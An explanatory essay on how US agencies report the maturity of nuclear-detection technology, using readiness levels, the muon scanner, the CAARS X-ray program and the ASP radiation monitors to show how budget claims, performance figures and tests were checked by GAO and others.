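# How Government Agencies and Developers Report the Maturity of Unproven Safety and Detection Technology

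## What a maturity claim is, who makes it and who checks it

A maturity claim is a statement about how close a technology is to working reliably in its intended use. Government agencies make such claims when they ask for money, and companies make them when they sell. Auditors who look at the same work sometimes disagree. The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office is the US office that develops radiation detectors. Its director, Gowadia (2016), told Senate appropriators that one of its research programs "has been successful" in turning near-term solutions into commercial products, such as a neutron-detecting material called stilbene. A year earlier, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had reviewed 189 research projects that the office started in fiscal years 2008 to 2013, at a cost of about $350 million. GAO concluded in *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*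 (2015) that the office could not demonstrate how far its projects contributed to its overall research goals.

A new detector material can reach the market even when nobody knows whether the program as a whole has made it harder to smuggle a weapon.

### Three meanings of "it works"

A maturity claim can mean that a device works in the laboratory, that it works in the field, or that it will work by a certain date. Laboratory results support only the first claim. The second needs results from the real setting, with the people who will use the device every day. The third is a forecast, and it makes sense to judge it by how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out.

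BioWatch, a US program that monitors the air for biological agents, has a record of such forecasts. *Potential Technologies for the BioWatch Program* (2014), from the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, reports that participants at a 2013 workshop sorted possible new detectors by the year they were expected to be ready, with one tier for 2016 and another for 2020. At a later workshop, the National Academies looked for systems that the program could deploy by 2027. A 2025 budget note in OpenOMB's *Research and Development* still lists biological detection under "Capability Development and Maturation". The target date had moved by years, though this does not prove that every candidate from 2013 failed.

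### The readiness scale

US agencies compare technologies with a nine-step scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs). Each step up requires testing a version closer to the finished product, in conditions closer to real use. A NASA researcher devised the original seven-level scale in 1974, and the Defense Department began formal assessments in the 1990s, according to GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). In a technology readiness assessment, a team conducts a structured review of the evidence and assigns levels to a program's critical technologies. A technology is critical if the system cannot meet its requirements without it and either the technology or its use is new.

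The history of one cargo scanner covers most of the scale. The scanner uses muons, natural particles from cosmic rays that pass through steel and even lead. Dense material made of heavy atoms, such as uranium, deflects muons more than other cargo does. Gas-filled tubes around a truck record each muon's path in and out. Software uses the change in angle to build a three-dimensional image, which gets sharper the longer the scan runs.

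*Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* (Medalia, 2009), a study for Congress, traces the scanner from Los Alamos National Laboratory to the company Decision Sciences. *DSIC Cosmic Ray Scanning* (Sossong, 2013), a company presentation, lists later milestones, and Defense Daily reported on the government's tests. The definitions below are the Defense Department's, from the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Technology Readiness Levels in the Department of Defense* (2014). The scanner's place at each level is an inference from its history, not an official rating.

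| Level | Definition | The muon scanner | Source for the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Heavy, dense material deflects muons more strongly | Medalia |
| 2 | Technology concept and/or application formulated | Los Alamos scientists apply the effect to hidden nuclear material | Medalia |
| 3 | Analytical and experimental critical function and/or characteristic proof of concept | A small prototype, with a scan area of 6 by 6 feet, demonstrates detection of heavy elements | Medalia |
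| 4 | Component and/or breadboard validation in laboratory environment | The company reports that laboratory equipment can tell heavy elements from medium ones | Medalia |
| 5 | Component and/or breadboard validation in relevant environment | 2008–2009: a larger scanner at Los Alamos images part of a vehicle, with clutter | Medalia |
| 6 | System/subsystem model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | 2009–2011: a rebuilt scanner near San Diego, then the first truck scanner | Medalia; Sossong |
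| 7 | System prototype demonstration in an operational environment | 2012: installation at Freeport Container Port in the Bahamas | Sossong |
| 8 | Actual system completed and qualified through test and demonstration | By 2015: a US government test of the system, which could supply evidence for this level | Defense Daily |
| 9 | Actual system proven through successful mission operations | Continuous use at Freeport since 2012; proof would take an operational test report | Defense Daily |

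A "breadboard" is a rough assembly of parts that engineers build to see whether they work together.

In 2012 the company described its scanner in terms that fit several maturity levels. In August Decision Sciences (2012) announced the deployment of its first "fully operational" scanner at Freeport, which corresponds to level 9. In September Decision Sciences (2012) announced a $2.7 million contract for an "Advanced Technology Demonstration", in which the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office would evaluate the scanner's effectiveness and readiness for production. According to the Office's *Transformational and Applied Research Directorate*, such demonstrations take place in a simulated operational environment, which corresponds to level 6. In November the head of the company told Cargo Security International that the August event had been a "demonstration" and that the company was still analysing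 data. The evidence from that year best fits level 7, a prototype in a real port. When the tests ended in 2015, Decision Sciences (2015) reported that the government was still analysing the results.

Some evidence suggests that readiness levels predict problems in programs. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) examined 23 technologies in commercial products and weapon systems. Programs whose key technologies were at levels 6 to 8 at launch were meeting their cost, schedule and performance requirements. Defense programs that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had significant cost increases and delays. One anti-armor munition, with key technologies at levels 2 and 3, ran 88 percent over cost and 62 percent over schedule. However, the sample was small, GAO had picked the commercial firms for their success, and the technologies' managers supplied the ratings after the fact. The managers may have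 remembered a troubled technology as less mature than it seemed at the time.

### What a readiness level leaves out

GAO cautions in its guide that a readiness assessment does not measure a project's risk or its ability to meet cost, schedule or performance goals. For a detection device, the most important omission is how often it makes mistakes. Two figures describe this:

- **Detection rate** = threats flagged ÷ all threats present. The remaining threats are misses, or false negatives.
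- **False alarm rate** = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases.

If an operator makes a detector more sensitive, it catches more threats but also raises more false alarms. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a machine that flagged every container would detect every bomb. Engineers plot one rate against the other in a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which a panel of 12 experts convened by GAO recommended as an objective way to evaluate the trade-off.

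Low false alarm rates are expensive to confirm. Medalia notes that buyers often require a rate of one in ten thousand or lower, and that statistical proof would take hundreds of thousands or millions of trials. In 10,000 harmless passes, a detector with exactly that rate would give one false alarm on average, but could easily give none or three by chance. In 300,000 passes it would give about 30, which is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third. Engineers would have to repeat the trials for each detector setting and type of cargo. Few can afford that many trials, so developers turn to computer simulation.

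The early claims for the muon scanner relied heavily on simulation. In June 2009 the company estimated that the scanner could clear most containers in under a minute with 95 percent confidence, and find a cube of heavy material 5 centimetres on a side. That estimate came from simulated data and laboratory-scale experiments, not from a full-sized machine scanning loaded containers in commerce. Leon Feinstein, the government's manager for the prototype's tests, told Medalia that a 10-centimetre cube, which has eight times the volume, would take 2 to 20 minutes, and he called 2 minutes "a hopeful low end". His figures were also estimates. The company and Feinstein could have agreed on the scanner's readiness level and still disagreed about whether it would be useful at a busy port.

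A careful assessment does contain some of this information. For example, GAO asks assessors to check that a test was repeated enough times for statistical significance. But a single number leaves out these details, so a high level is sometimes only an entry requirement for further testing. In a notice in SAM Daily (2023), the US government invited makers to submit portable radiation detectors for a test campaign, but accepted prototypes only at level 7 or above.

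A maturity level also leaves out cost and fit with the user's work. GAO found in 1999 that Jaguar's engineers had turned down a night-vision system at level 8 because it missed their cost target. Robert Mayo, a manager at the National Nuclear Security Administration, told Medalia that muon scanners were impractical for screening because of their size and likely scan times. A level also applies only to the setting of the test. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council point out that a mature product may be less ready for a particular system than a less mature one.

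Finally, Medalia describes how smugglers might adapt by dividing uranium into pieces too small for the muon scanner to detect, or by mixing pellets of it with lighter material. Smugglers using either tactic would face the added difficulty of shaping the metal into a weapon inside the United States. Simulations can also miss adaptation, because modellers typically add the radiation signature of a threat to that of ordinary cargo, whereas a real smuggler might arrange the cargo to hide the threat. The modellers had not simulated this because predicting an adversary's behaviour was outside their expertise.

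### Who writes the claims, and for whom

Maturity claims appear in four main kinds of document. In a **budget justification**, an agency tells the legislature what it has achieved and why it needs money. Analysts also rely on these documents. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*, on the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) request for fiscal 2027, takes some of its figures from the department's justifications. Budget justifications and the accompanying testimony often present past results alongside future plans. Gowadia, for instance, followed the remark about past success with a plan to bring a new material for pocket-sized radiation detectors to "proof-of-concept". That phrase belongs at level 3 on the readiness scale, but the detection office also used it for a demonstration at the end of exploratory research, so readers have to find out which meaning applies.

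Agencies write **progress reports**, usually covering a year's work, for their leaders, partners and the public. In its review of 2025, reprinted in UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate*, the research arm of the Department of Homeland Security wrote that it had "advanced" missions by "delivering innovative technologies". These verbs could describe either a finished system or a promising trial.

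The people who ran a test write the **test report**, mainly for the managers who decide whether to continue the project or buy the technology. A useful report identifies the testers, describes how the conditions differed from real use, and lists the problems the testers met. It is the best evidence of the four, though it covers only what the test was designed to measure.

**Public statements**, such as press releases and product pages, are for customers, investors and journalists. They can be accurate and still mislead. In 2014, for example, Decision Sciences announced that its scanner had earned a federal designation under a law that promotes anti-terrorism technology. MarineLink's *DSIC Earns Homeland Security SAFETY Act Designation* (2014) gives the designation's full name, which includes the words "Developmental Testing and Evaluation". A reader who overlooked those words could miss that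 the technology was still being tested.

### Who checks them

The kind of test available partly determines what a checker can establish. Engineers run a **developmental test** to find and fix faults while they are still building a technology, so failures at this stage are normal and useful. In an **operational test**, ordinary users run the finished system in realistic conditions. The Defense Department associates developmental tests with level 8 and operational tests with level 9. GAO's experts made a related distinction between testing one part, such as an algorithm, and testing the whole system, including its operator. A test of the algorithm alone does not show how a tired officer will respond to its alarms.

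GAO is the most clearly independent of the agencies it audits, because it works for Congress. For its 2015 audit, it examined documents and project data and interviewed officials and likely users, such as border officers and the Coast Guard. Even with this access, GAO could report only that it was unclear how the detection office's projects matched known gaps in the country's defences, because the office had not documented this.

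Inspectors general are auditors inside the departments. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives them access to their department's records and requires them to report to its head and to Congress. They are closer to the programs than GAO is, but they belong to the organisation they examine.

Operational testers can handle the equipment and watch people use it. Their independence depends on who employs and pays them. The Defense Department funds operational testing through a separate account, for which it requested about $416 million for fiscal 2026, out of $179 billion for all research, development and testing, according to its *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget*. This makes it harder for a program manager to cut the testers' funding. The muon scanner's tester was less independent, because the same office was also responsible for developing new detectors.

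National laboratories are hard to replace as judges of a detector because few other organisations can match their physicists and nuclear materials, but they are also paid developers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory received about $21.5 million from the detection office for 11 of the projects in GAO's audit. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Muon Scattering Tomography* records that Los Alamos licensed its muon technique exclusively to Decision Sciences. By 2009 the company had paid the laboratory about $7 million for further work. A favourable opinion from Los Alamos is therefore expert evidence about the physics but not an independent check on the product.

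Someone who has only the claim can still ask most of an auditor's questions. Does the wording match the program's actual status? Is the performance figure a measurement, a calculation or a goal? Was the test fair and large enough? Has anyone validated the method for this use? Who gains if the technology sounds more finished than it is?

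## Comparing a budget request with the program's actual status

Putting an agency's program decisions and budget requests in date order can show whether the wording of a request matched the program's status when Congress received it. The Cargo Advanced Automated Radiography System (CAARS), an X-ray system for finding shielded nuclear material, is a well-documented case. In a September 2010 statement to the Senate, GAO compared three years of budget requests with the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office's decisions about the program. By then, officials and senators had also discussed the program in public.

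The office started CAARS because smugglers can hide nuclear material from the radiation monitors at US ports by wrapping it in lead. The monitors detect radiation that escapes from a container, which lead can block. An X-ray machine sends radiation through the cargo, and dense material stands out in the image. Shielding makes the dense area in the image larger, as the Congressional Research Service (2009) explained in a survey that included two CAARS systems.

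Customs and Border Protection, which inspects cargo at the border, already used X-ray machines in secondary inspection, where officers look more closely at a small percentage of vehicles and containers. The detection office wanted to use CAARS as well in the primary lanes, which nearly all traffic passes through. Officers there cannot study an image of every truck without delaying trade, so software would have to recognise the dense material automatically.

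### What officials wrote and what was true

The Department of Homeland Security gave an early description of CAARS in a capital-asset filing, the form a US agency uses to justify a large investment to the White House budget office. *DHS Exhibit 300 Public Release BY08* (2007), submitted in August 2006, promises that CAARS "will automatically detect high density material" and identify threats "without impacting commerce flow, with accuracy". It also uses the present tense, stating that CAARS "is next generation capable within 3 years of inception" and that the program "provides nuclear detection systems for cargo screening". The development contracts were not awarded until a month after the filing was submitted.

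The table compares such descriptions with the program's status at the time. GAO paraphrased the budget justifications rather than quoting them, so the entries for fiscal 2009 to 2011 use GAO's wording, not the department's. The right-hand column also comes from GAO. A US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year, and the request reaches Congress some months before that.

| Date | What officials wrote | What was true |
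|---|---|---|
| 2005 | The detection office plans CAARS for primary and secondary inspection lanes | The office and the customs agency have few, if any, in-depth discussions about the primary lanes |
| August 2006 | Capital-asset filing: CAARS "will automatically detect" dense material without slowing trade | Automatic detection depends on immature software |
| September 2006 | Contracts with three companies; expected cost of up to $1.5 billion; production to begin in August 2008 | The program has no mission needs statement and no document describing how officers would use the machines |
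| December 2007 | The office announces a "course correction" | The office cancels acquisition and deployment, keeps CAARS as a research program and decides against a cost-benefit analysis |
| Early 2008: request for fiscal 2009 | The office and the customs agency have successfully developed a preliminary production and deployment program; the machines will have little or no impact on customs operations | The office no longer plans to buy the machines, and customs officials have told it that they do not want them |
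| 2009: request for fiscal 2010 | The technology is less mature than first estimated, but successful development is still feasible; testing will lead to a cost-benefit analysis, a prototype and a pilot deployment | The office plans no cost-benefit analysis; it starts testing the prototypes that autumn |
| Early 2010: request for fiscal 2011 | Testing will lead to a cost-benefit analysis, a prototype and a pilot deployment | The office still plans no cost-benefit analysis; it finishes testing in March |
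| September 2010 | The office expects to report the test results by the end of the month | No machine is in use at a port, final results for two of the three machines are not available, and the office has spent about $113 million |

### Why the office cancelled the purchase

GAO found three causes, the simplest being that the machines did not fit in the existing primary inspection lanes. Customs officials also expected them to cause significant delays. The two agencies gave GAO different accounts of how this went unnoticed for so long. Detection officials said they had asked for the customs agency's requirements and it had been slow to respond. Senior customs officials said the detection office had not tried to meet with them at the beginning. Meanwhile, the office developed the machines to customs specifications for secondary inspection, without knowing that these were unsuitable for the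 primary lanes. In GAO's view, an early meeting would probably have removed any reason to go ahead.

The office had also skipped the reviews that might have exposed the problem. Department policy required an annual review by the department and a mission needs statement, which formally acknowledges that an acquisition is justified, but CAARS had neither. It also lacked a concept of operations, which would have described how customs officers were to use the machines in the primary lanes. Writing one would have required considering the trucks, lanes and scanners together.

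The 2006 filing shows that a recorded approval can mean little. In it, the department reported that its investment committee had approved CAARS in May 2006, although the program had no mission needs statement. Officials also answered "No" to the question of whether CAARS was on the department's list of high-risk investments. That answer reveals almost nothing about the technology, because the question was in a section for information technology projects, and the department had stated that CAARS was not one.

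The third cause was the software, because automatic detection depended on the rapid development of immature algorithms. Detection officials acknowledged to GAO that they went ahead despite this. They thought the algorithms would probably be ready for production within the two years they had allowed. Without the algorithms, an officer would have had to interpret each image, causing the delays that automation was supposed to prevent. The officials later agreed that the algorithms' readiness level had been too low for an acquisition. Early in the program, neither the office nor the department had a clearly defined way to describe a technology's maturity.

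The office gave a different explanation in public. In *Container Security*, Gallaway (2009), the office's acting director, told a House appropriations subcommittee that commercial technology had advanced since the program began, and that the office had learned from its troubled program for new radiation monitors not to develop and buy a high-risk technology at the same time. The second reason is consistent with GAO's finding about the software. But Gallaway did not mention the size of the lanes or the customs agency's objections, so his listeners could have concluded that the office had simply improved how it buys technology.

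### Accomplishments, plans and judgements of feasibility

The sentences in the three justifications make different kinds of claim, and each kind calls for a different record.

An accomplishment has already happened, so the agency should have a document or an object to show for it. The fiscal 2009 request listed a "successfully developed" production and deployment program as an accomplishment, in GAO's paraphrase. The program that the two agencies had supposedly developed was a preliminary plan for making and installing machines, not a working machine. A dated plan signed by both agencies would confirm the statement, and minutes of the meeting at which customs officials rejected the machines would show that the plan no longer had a user. Someone may have drafted such a plan before December 2007, which would make the statement literally true. Even so, it was out of date when Congress read it,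 because the office had cancelled the production and deployment that the plan was for.

A plan in a budget request is false if the agency had already decided not to carry it out, but not merely because it later failed. Checking the plan therefore requires looking for a decision that predates the request. For fiscal 2010 and 2011, the department described a sequence in which testing would lead to a cost-benefit analysis, the rapid development of a prototype, and then a pilot deployment at a port. The office did run the tests, with scientists from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. But officials told GAO that they had decided against the cost-benefit analysis in 2007, when they cancelled the acquisition, because agencies generally need such an analysis only to justify going forward with an acquisition. The department therefore included the analysis in its plans for both years after the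 office had decided not to do it.

That mistake was important because readers who knew how the office used cost-benefit analyses would have taken the promise of one for CAARS as a sign that the office might still buy the machines. In *The Department of Homeland Security's R&D Budget Priorities for Fiscal Year 2009*, Oxford (2008), then the office's director, told a House subcommittee that test results from the office's technology demonstrations went into a preliminary cost-benefit analysis, which helped to determine whether a technology should move on to acquisition.

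The fiscal 2009 request also forecast that the machines would have little or no impact on customs operations. Evidence for this would come from the dimensions of the machine and the lane, the time per scan, and a trial at a working port. Customs officials had already told the office that the machine's size and scan time were problems. Even by September 2010, no CAARS machine had been tested in a port environment.

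For fiscal 2010 the department conceded that CAARS was less mature than it had first estimated, but maintained that successful development was still feasible. A claim of feasibility is hard to refute if it doesn't specify a date, a cost or a level of performance. To support its claim, the department would have needed a definition of success, a readiness assessment of the software, and detection and false alarm rates from tests. The office did not start testing the prototypes until the autumn of 2009, after the request had gone to Congress, so no test results supported the claim, though GAO did not show that it was wrong. Engineers might eventually have produced software that found dense material reliably, but the machines still would not have fitted the lanes, so successful development would not have made them deployable.

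A careful reader could have discovered part of the problem in 2009 without an auditor's access. In *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism*, his September 2008 opening statement as chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, Lieberman (2008) said that the program had "essentially been abandoned" and the office had halted the acquisition. Gallaway confirmed the change to appropriators in April 2009. Either statement was enough to raise doubts about a pilot deployment.

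Other clues to the program's status were weaker. Three months after CAARS became a research program, Oxford did not mention it in his testimony on research priorities. The Department of Homeland Security's summary of the fiscal 2010 budget left CAARS out of the chapter on nuclear detection and showed no request for the office's systems acquisition account, which had received about $153 million the year before. That account paid for many kinds of equipment, so the lack of a request is not evidence about CAARS in particular. The decision against a cost-benefit analysis became known only when GAO interviewed the officials.

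### Whether the office misled Congress

GAO called the description of CAARS in the justifications "misleading" because it did not reflect the program's actual status. GAO was judging the text and its effect on readers, and did not address what the writers intended. The criticism grew sharper as others repeated it. In the headline of its press release *Senators Strafe DHS for Nuclear Detection Program Failures*, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee accused the department of "misleading" Congress. The trade reporter Biesecker, in *Citing GAO, Lieberman Says DNDO Misled Hill On Progress of CAARS Effort*, wrote that Lieberman had charged the office with misleading Congress in its budget requests for several years after it decided to end the procurement.

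Senator Lieberman's prepared remarks for the hearing, in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2010), focus on waste and do not include the charge. He said about $400 million had been spent on CAARS and the new radiation monitors together, "with little or nothing to show for it".

Detection officials put it much more mildly to GAO, agreeing that the language in the justifications "lacked clarity". That is a fair description of the sentence about a successfully developed program, since readers could take "program" to mean either a plan or a machine. It does not fit the promise of a cost-benefit analysis, which was clear but wrong.

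Officials talked openly about the cancellation, which is the best evidence against a plan to hide it from Congress. Lieberman knew of it in September 2008, two years before he made his charge, and he attributed the phrase "course correction" to the office. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (2008) lists the office's director and a senior customs official as witnesses for that day's hearing. Gallaway, the office's acting director, later announced the cancellation to the House subcommittee that handles the department's funding.

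The office could still be accused of letting Congress believe that CAARS might lead to deployment after the office had ruled that out. Gallaway said that CAARS had become a research program, but he did not say in his prepared testimony that the office had ruled out a cost-benefit analysis. A legislator could have heard him and still believed the department's account of a later pilot. In 2008 Lieberman raised a complaint from GAO's investigators that the office had refused them detailed documents and told its contractors not to cooperate. If the complaint was accurate, the office was less open with auditors than its testimony suggests, but that would not show who wrote the budget texts or why.

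Carelessness could also explain much of the record. Agencies draft their justifications months in advance, so staff may have written the fiscal 2009 text before the December 2007 decision. They may then have reused parts of the fiscal 2010 text in the fiscal 2011 text. Neither possibility excuses the promise of an analysis in 2009, more than a year after the cancellation, but a budget writer who had not spoken to the program's managers might have made it in good faith. Drafts, review comments or emails could settle whether the deception was deliberate, but GAO cited none. On the available evidence, the texts misled readers and the office was responsible for correcting them, but intent to deceive remains unproven.

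Most of the $113 million spent on CAARS probably came from budgets that the department had proposed before the cancellation. The department's 2006 filing listed $18.3 million for the program in fiscal 2006, $30.3 million for 2007 and $42.5 million for 2008, a total of about $91 million. If the office received and spent those amounts, only about $22 million came from the fiscal 2009 and 2010 budgets. That figure could be higher, because the 2008 amount was only a request. By stopping when it did, the office also avoided most of the expected $1.5 billion.

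### The end of CAARS

On 30 September 2010, about two weeks after GAO's statement, the office's new director, Warren Stern, told a House subcommittee that CAARS "will end essentially now". He added that the office would move any useful technology into other programs, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of the hearing, *The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office* (2011). By then some of the machines were in pieces and others were idle.

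GAO drew several lessons from the case, and most of them correspond to a document that a reader of a budget request can ask to see:

- Agencies should agree on their roles early. The evidence would be a signed agreement with the future user that includes the user's requirements.
- The department should review major programs at each key decision. The evidence would be dated records of those reviews, and not only a "Yes" on a form.
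- Research should be separate from acquisition. A separate budget line for each would show which of the two Congress is paying for.
- A technology should reach a high readiness level before the agency commits to production. A readiness assessment should cover the part that everything else depends on, which for CAARS was the software.
- Testers should try the device with the users' actual procedures before the agency decides to buy it. This calls for an operational test report.

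The first lesson had still not been learned in 2010. Detection officials had asked the customs agency for permission to collect data at a port with an improved X-ray machine. Customs officials told GAO that they had already bought, tested and deployed 11 of these machines in secondary inspection. The department was also about to move research on advanced X-ray systems from the detection office to its Science and Technology Directorate. Detection officials said that the directorate would continue the search for shielded nuclear material, but the directorate's officials told GAO that this was not a focus of their work.

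## Checking where a performance figure comes from

When the detection office's acting director told appropriators in 2009 why CAARS had become a research program, he mentioned lessons from a troubled program for new radiation monitors called advanced spectroscopic portals (ASPs). The office began work on ASPs in 2005 and originally expected to spend $2 billion to $3 billion replacing much of the equipment at US ports and border crossings. The department cancelled the program in 2011. The argument for buying ASPs depended on performance figures, so a reader has to find out whether anyone measured those figures and whether the test was fair and large enough.

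The existing monitors use plastic panels that detect radiation but cannot identify its source. Bananas, kitty litter and granite tile are naturally slightly radioactive and can set off an alarm. Customs officers then send the truck to secondary inspection, which typically takes about 15 minutes. The truck passes through a second monitor, and an officer uses a handheld device to identify the material. The office wanted the ASP to detect radiation and identify its source in one pass. Each radioactive material emits radiation at characteristic energies, and the ASP's software compares the energies it records with a library of known signatures.

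### Measured or assumed?

In May 2006 the office issued a cost-benefit analysis of the new monitors. Two months later the department announced contracts worth up to $1.2 billion with Raytheon, Canberra and Thermo. The office's main performance assumption was that an ASP would correctly identify highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a nuclear weapon, 95 percent of the time. This covered both bare uranium and "masked" uranium, which a smuggler has placed beside or inside a less dangerous radioactive material.

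The office had already tested prototypes from ten companies in Nevada in 2005, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, had analysed the data. In October 2006 GAO compared the results with the assumption. Prototypes from the three winning companies had identified bare highly enriched uranium only 70 to 88 percent of the time. With masked material, the three companies' prototypes were right 53, 45 and 17 percent of the time. The masked results also include depleted uranium, so they do not measure performance on weapons material alone.

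NIST delivered its report in June 2006, shortly after the first version of the analysis, but the office issued a revised version that same month. Its officials told GAO that the monitors could not yet reach 95 percent, and that they had assumed that figure because the monitors would reach it at some point. They did not explain how or say when.

The officials said the figure came from the ASP's performance specification. GAO read the specification and found that it required the ASP to identify highly enriched uranium but set no success rate for doing so. The 95 percent in the specification applied to detecting a different material, californium-252, and detecting a material is easier than identifying it. An ASP that sounds an alarm at a container of uranium but labels the contents kitty litter has detected the uranium without identifying it.

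The table sets the office's main inputs beside the evidence that GAO found.

| Input | What the office used | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| ASP identifies bare highly enriched uranium | 95 percent | 70 to 88 percent in the 2005 tests |
| ASP identifies masked uranium | 95 percent | 53, 45 and 17 percent in the 2005 tests |
| Performance of the plastic monitors | A 2004 field test of a monitor with one panel, without highly enriched uranium | Ports use monitors with four panels; the office tested plastic monitors in Nevada in 2005 but did not use the results |
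| Price of a plastic monitor | $130,959 | About $55,000 on average |
| Working life of both kinds of monitor | 5 years | Officials considered 10 years more reasonable |
| Cost of missed threats | Left out | Miss rates of about 45 to just over 80 percent in the 2005 tests |

Oxford, then the office's director, defended the analysis in a letter that GAO printed with its report. He wrote that the 2005 tests were meant to help choose contractors, not to establish what a finished system could do, and promised further tests before full production. Prototypes usually improve, so his point is reasonable, but it does not support the 95 percent figure. The office could have calculated the benefits twice, once with the measured rates and once with the target, to show how much of the case for buying ASPs depended on improvements that had not happened yet.

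Leaving out the cost of misses was arguably a more serious flaw than the optimistic detection rate. The office counted the benefit of fewer false alarms, which would save inspection time and reduce delays to trade. Customs officials, however, told GAO in 2007 that the existing system did not have a significant impact on commerce. A full analysis would also have included the expected loss from missed threats:

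expected loss = number of smuggling attempts × share that the system misses × damage from each success

Nobody knows the number of smuggling attempts, and the damage from a nuclear explosion is hard to price, but an analyst can try several values for each and see whether the choice of monitor changes. It is unclear which monitor this would have favoured. If ASPs missed less uranium than the existing equipment, leaving out these values understated the benefit of ASPs. But a plastic monitor sends every truck that triggers it to secondary inspection, whereas an ASP in the primary lane could misidentify masked uranium as a harmless material and let the truck leave. The handheld device used in secondary inspection might make the same error, so the comparison has to cover the whole sequence of inspections.

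The inflated price made the existing monitors look like worse value. An ASP cost about $377,000, almost seven times the $55,000 the department was actually paying for a plastic monitor but less than three times the price in the analysis. Oxford said the office had chosen the highest published price because the current contract was about to expire and the monitors would probably cost more. Officials at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which managed the deployment of the monitors, told GAO that the future price would almost certainly be lower than the analysis assumed. The short working life also favoured ASPs, because the office set annual maintenance at 10 percent of the purchase price. Counting only five years left out about $181 million in maintenance for ASPs alone.

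The Lexington Institute, a US think tank, dismissed these objections in an issue brief. It called the trade-off between sensors that work and sensors that do not "infinite", and said the same of the trade-off between stopping a bomb at the border and losing a city. The stakes are enormous, but the institute assumed that ASPs worked and the existing monitors did not, when the tests were supposed to establish whether that was true.

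### A fair test?

In October 2006 Congress barred the office from funding full-scale procurement of ASPs until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that they would bring "a significant increase in operational effectiveness". The office therefore ran new tests in Nevada in February and March 2007. The department had scheduled the certification for 26 June and wanted 225 ASPs in place by the end of 2008.

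In testimony that September, GAO called the test methods biased. Before the formal tests, the office had held "dry runs" and "dress rehearsals" in which the contractors collected data on the radiation from the test materials and adjusted their software to identify those materials. Almost all the materials in the formal tests, and most of the combinations of radioactive source, masking and shielding, were identical to those in the rehearsals. An ASP's score therefore measured how well it recognised signatures that its makers had just prepared it for, although they could not prepare it in this way for a smuggler's material.

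The handheld devices, by contrast, faced a harder test than they would have in the field. When a reading is inconclusive or indicates a threat, customs officers are supposed to send the data to the agency's scientists, who have better software and more training. The office left this step out, although it had said in its test plan that it would follow customs procedures as far as possible. ASPs were competing with the handheld devices for use in secondary inspection, so the omission widened the apparent performance gap between them.

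GAO also objected to the masking materials. Officials from the Department of Energy and its laboratories had warned the office in November 2006 that the materials emitted too little radiation to hide nuclear material in a container. The office replied that it could not obtain stronger ones before the certification deadline, and that its materials matched the average emissions of cargo at a New York terminal. An average is a poor guide because a smuggler can choose unusually radioactive cargo. At one European port, a significant share of the cargo exceeded even the average level for shipments that set off alarms.

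The office had asked Sandia National Laboratories to look for weaknesses in the monitors and test plans, and Sandia reached a more favourable conclusion. Its experts ran their own tests with different materials and scenarios, without telling the ASP makers or operators what was in the containers. They also checked the office's reported results against the underlying data, found them consistent, and concluded that the assessment "was not biased". They saw no sign that the contractors or the test team had manipulated the monitors' performance.

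In its September 2008 report, GAO answered that Sandia was describing the data, while GAO's criticism concerned the methods. Both findings can be true, because a team can honestly record every result of a test whose design favours one side. Sandia had not commented on the rehearsals or the missing step in the handheld procedure, though it recommended ways to make the tests more rigorous. Sandia's own tests were also less blind than they might sound, since GAO had found that operators calibrated the ASPs every day with some of the nuclear materials used in the tests.

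GAO restated its accusation of bias in 2008, in the same report that discussed Sandia's findings, and repeated it to a House subcommittee in November 2009. This contradicts the Lexington Institute's claim that GAO had later been forced to acknowledge that the accusation was untrue. The institute had a better argument when it complained that the government had installed the existing monitors without testing them. If so, nobody could assume that they were adequate, but that was a reason to test both systems carefully under the same conditions, which the office had not done in 2007.

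### How much a small test can prove

The office had divided its 2007 work in Nevada into phases. In Phase 1, which was meant to support certification, it repeated each test 15 to 60 times. In Phase 2 it wrote the Phase 1 report. In Phase 3 it tried a wider range of materials, shielding and speeds to improve the software, but repeated each test only 1 to 10 times. According to the Phase 3 plan, the results would not support a production decision. Oxford reversed this at the September 2007 hearing, before anyone had written the Phase 3 report, and said that the Secretary could consider the results.

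Whether that was reasonable depends on how much a few runs can show. Suppose that an ASP identifies a certain source with probability *p* on each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance that it succeeds in all of *n* runs is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. To find the lowest plausible value of *p* after a perfect score, a statistician asks how low it could be before such a score became very unlikely. With 95 percent confidence, "very unlikely" means a chance of 5 percent. For five successes in five runs:

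*p*⁵ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.55

A perfect score in five runs therefore supports only the claim that the monitor succeeds at least 55 percent of the time. If the statistician accepts 90 percent confidence instead, the equation becomes *p*⁵ = 0.10 and the limit rises to 63 percent. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives these limits:

| Runs, all successful | Lowest plausible rate, 95 percent confidence | Lowest plausible rate, 90 percent confidence |
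|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| 5 | 55 percent | 63 percent |
| 10 | 74 percent | 79 percent |
| 15 | 82 percent | 86 percent |
| 59 | 95 percent | 96 percent |

These are one-sided limits, which answer only the question of how bad the monitor could be.

GAO put the lower limit for five perfect runs at about 60 percent, but both the original report and its text version misprint the confidence level as "9 percent". The intended level is probably 95 percent, because GAO says elsewhere in the report that its ranges use that level unless otherwise noted. The simple calculation cannot confirm this, since 60 percent lies between the limits for 95 and 90 percent confidence. GAO took the figure from the office's classified test report, and the statisticians behind that report may have rounded it or used another formula. Two common alternatives, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, give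 lower limits of 57 and 62 percent for a two-sided 95 percent range. With any of these limits, five runs were far too few to support a claim of 95 percent.

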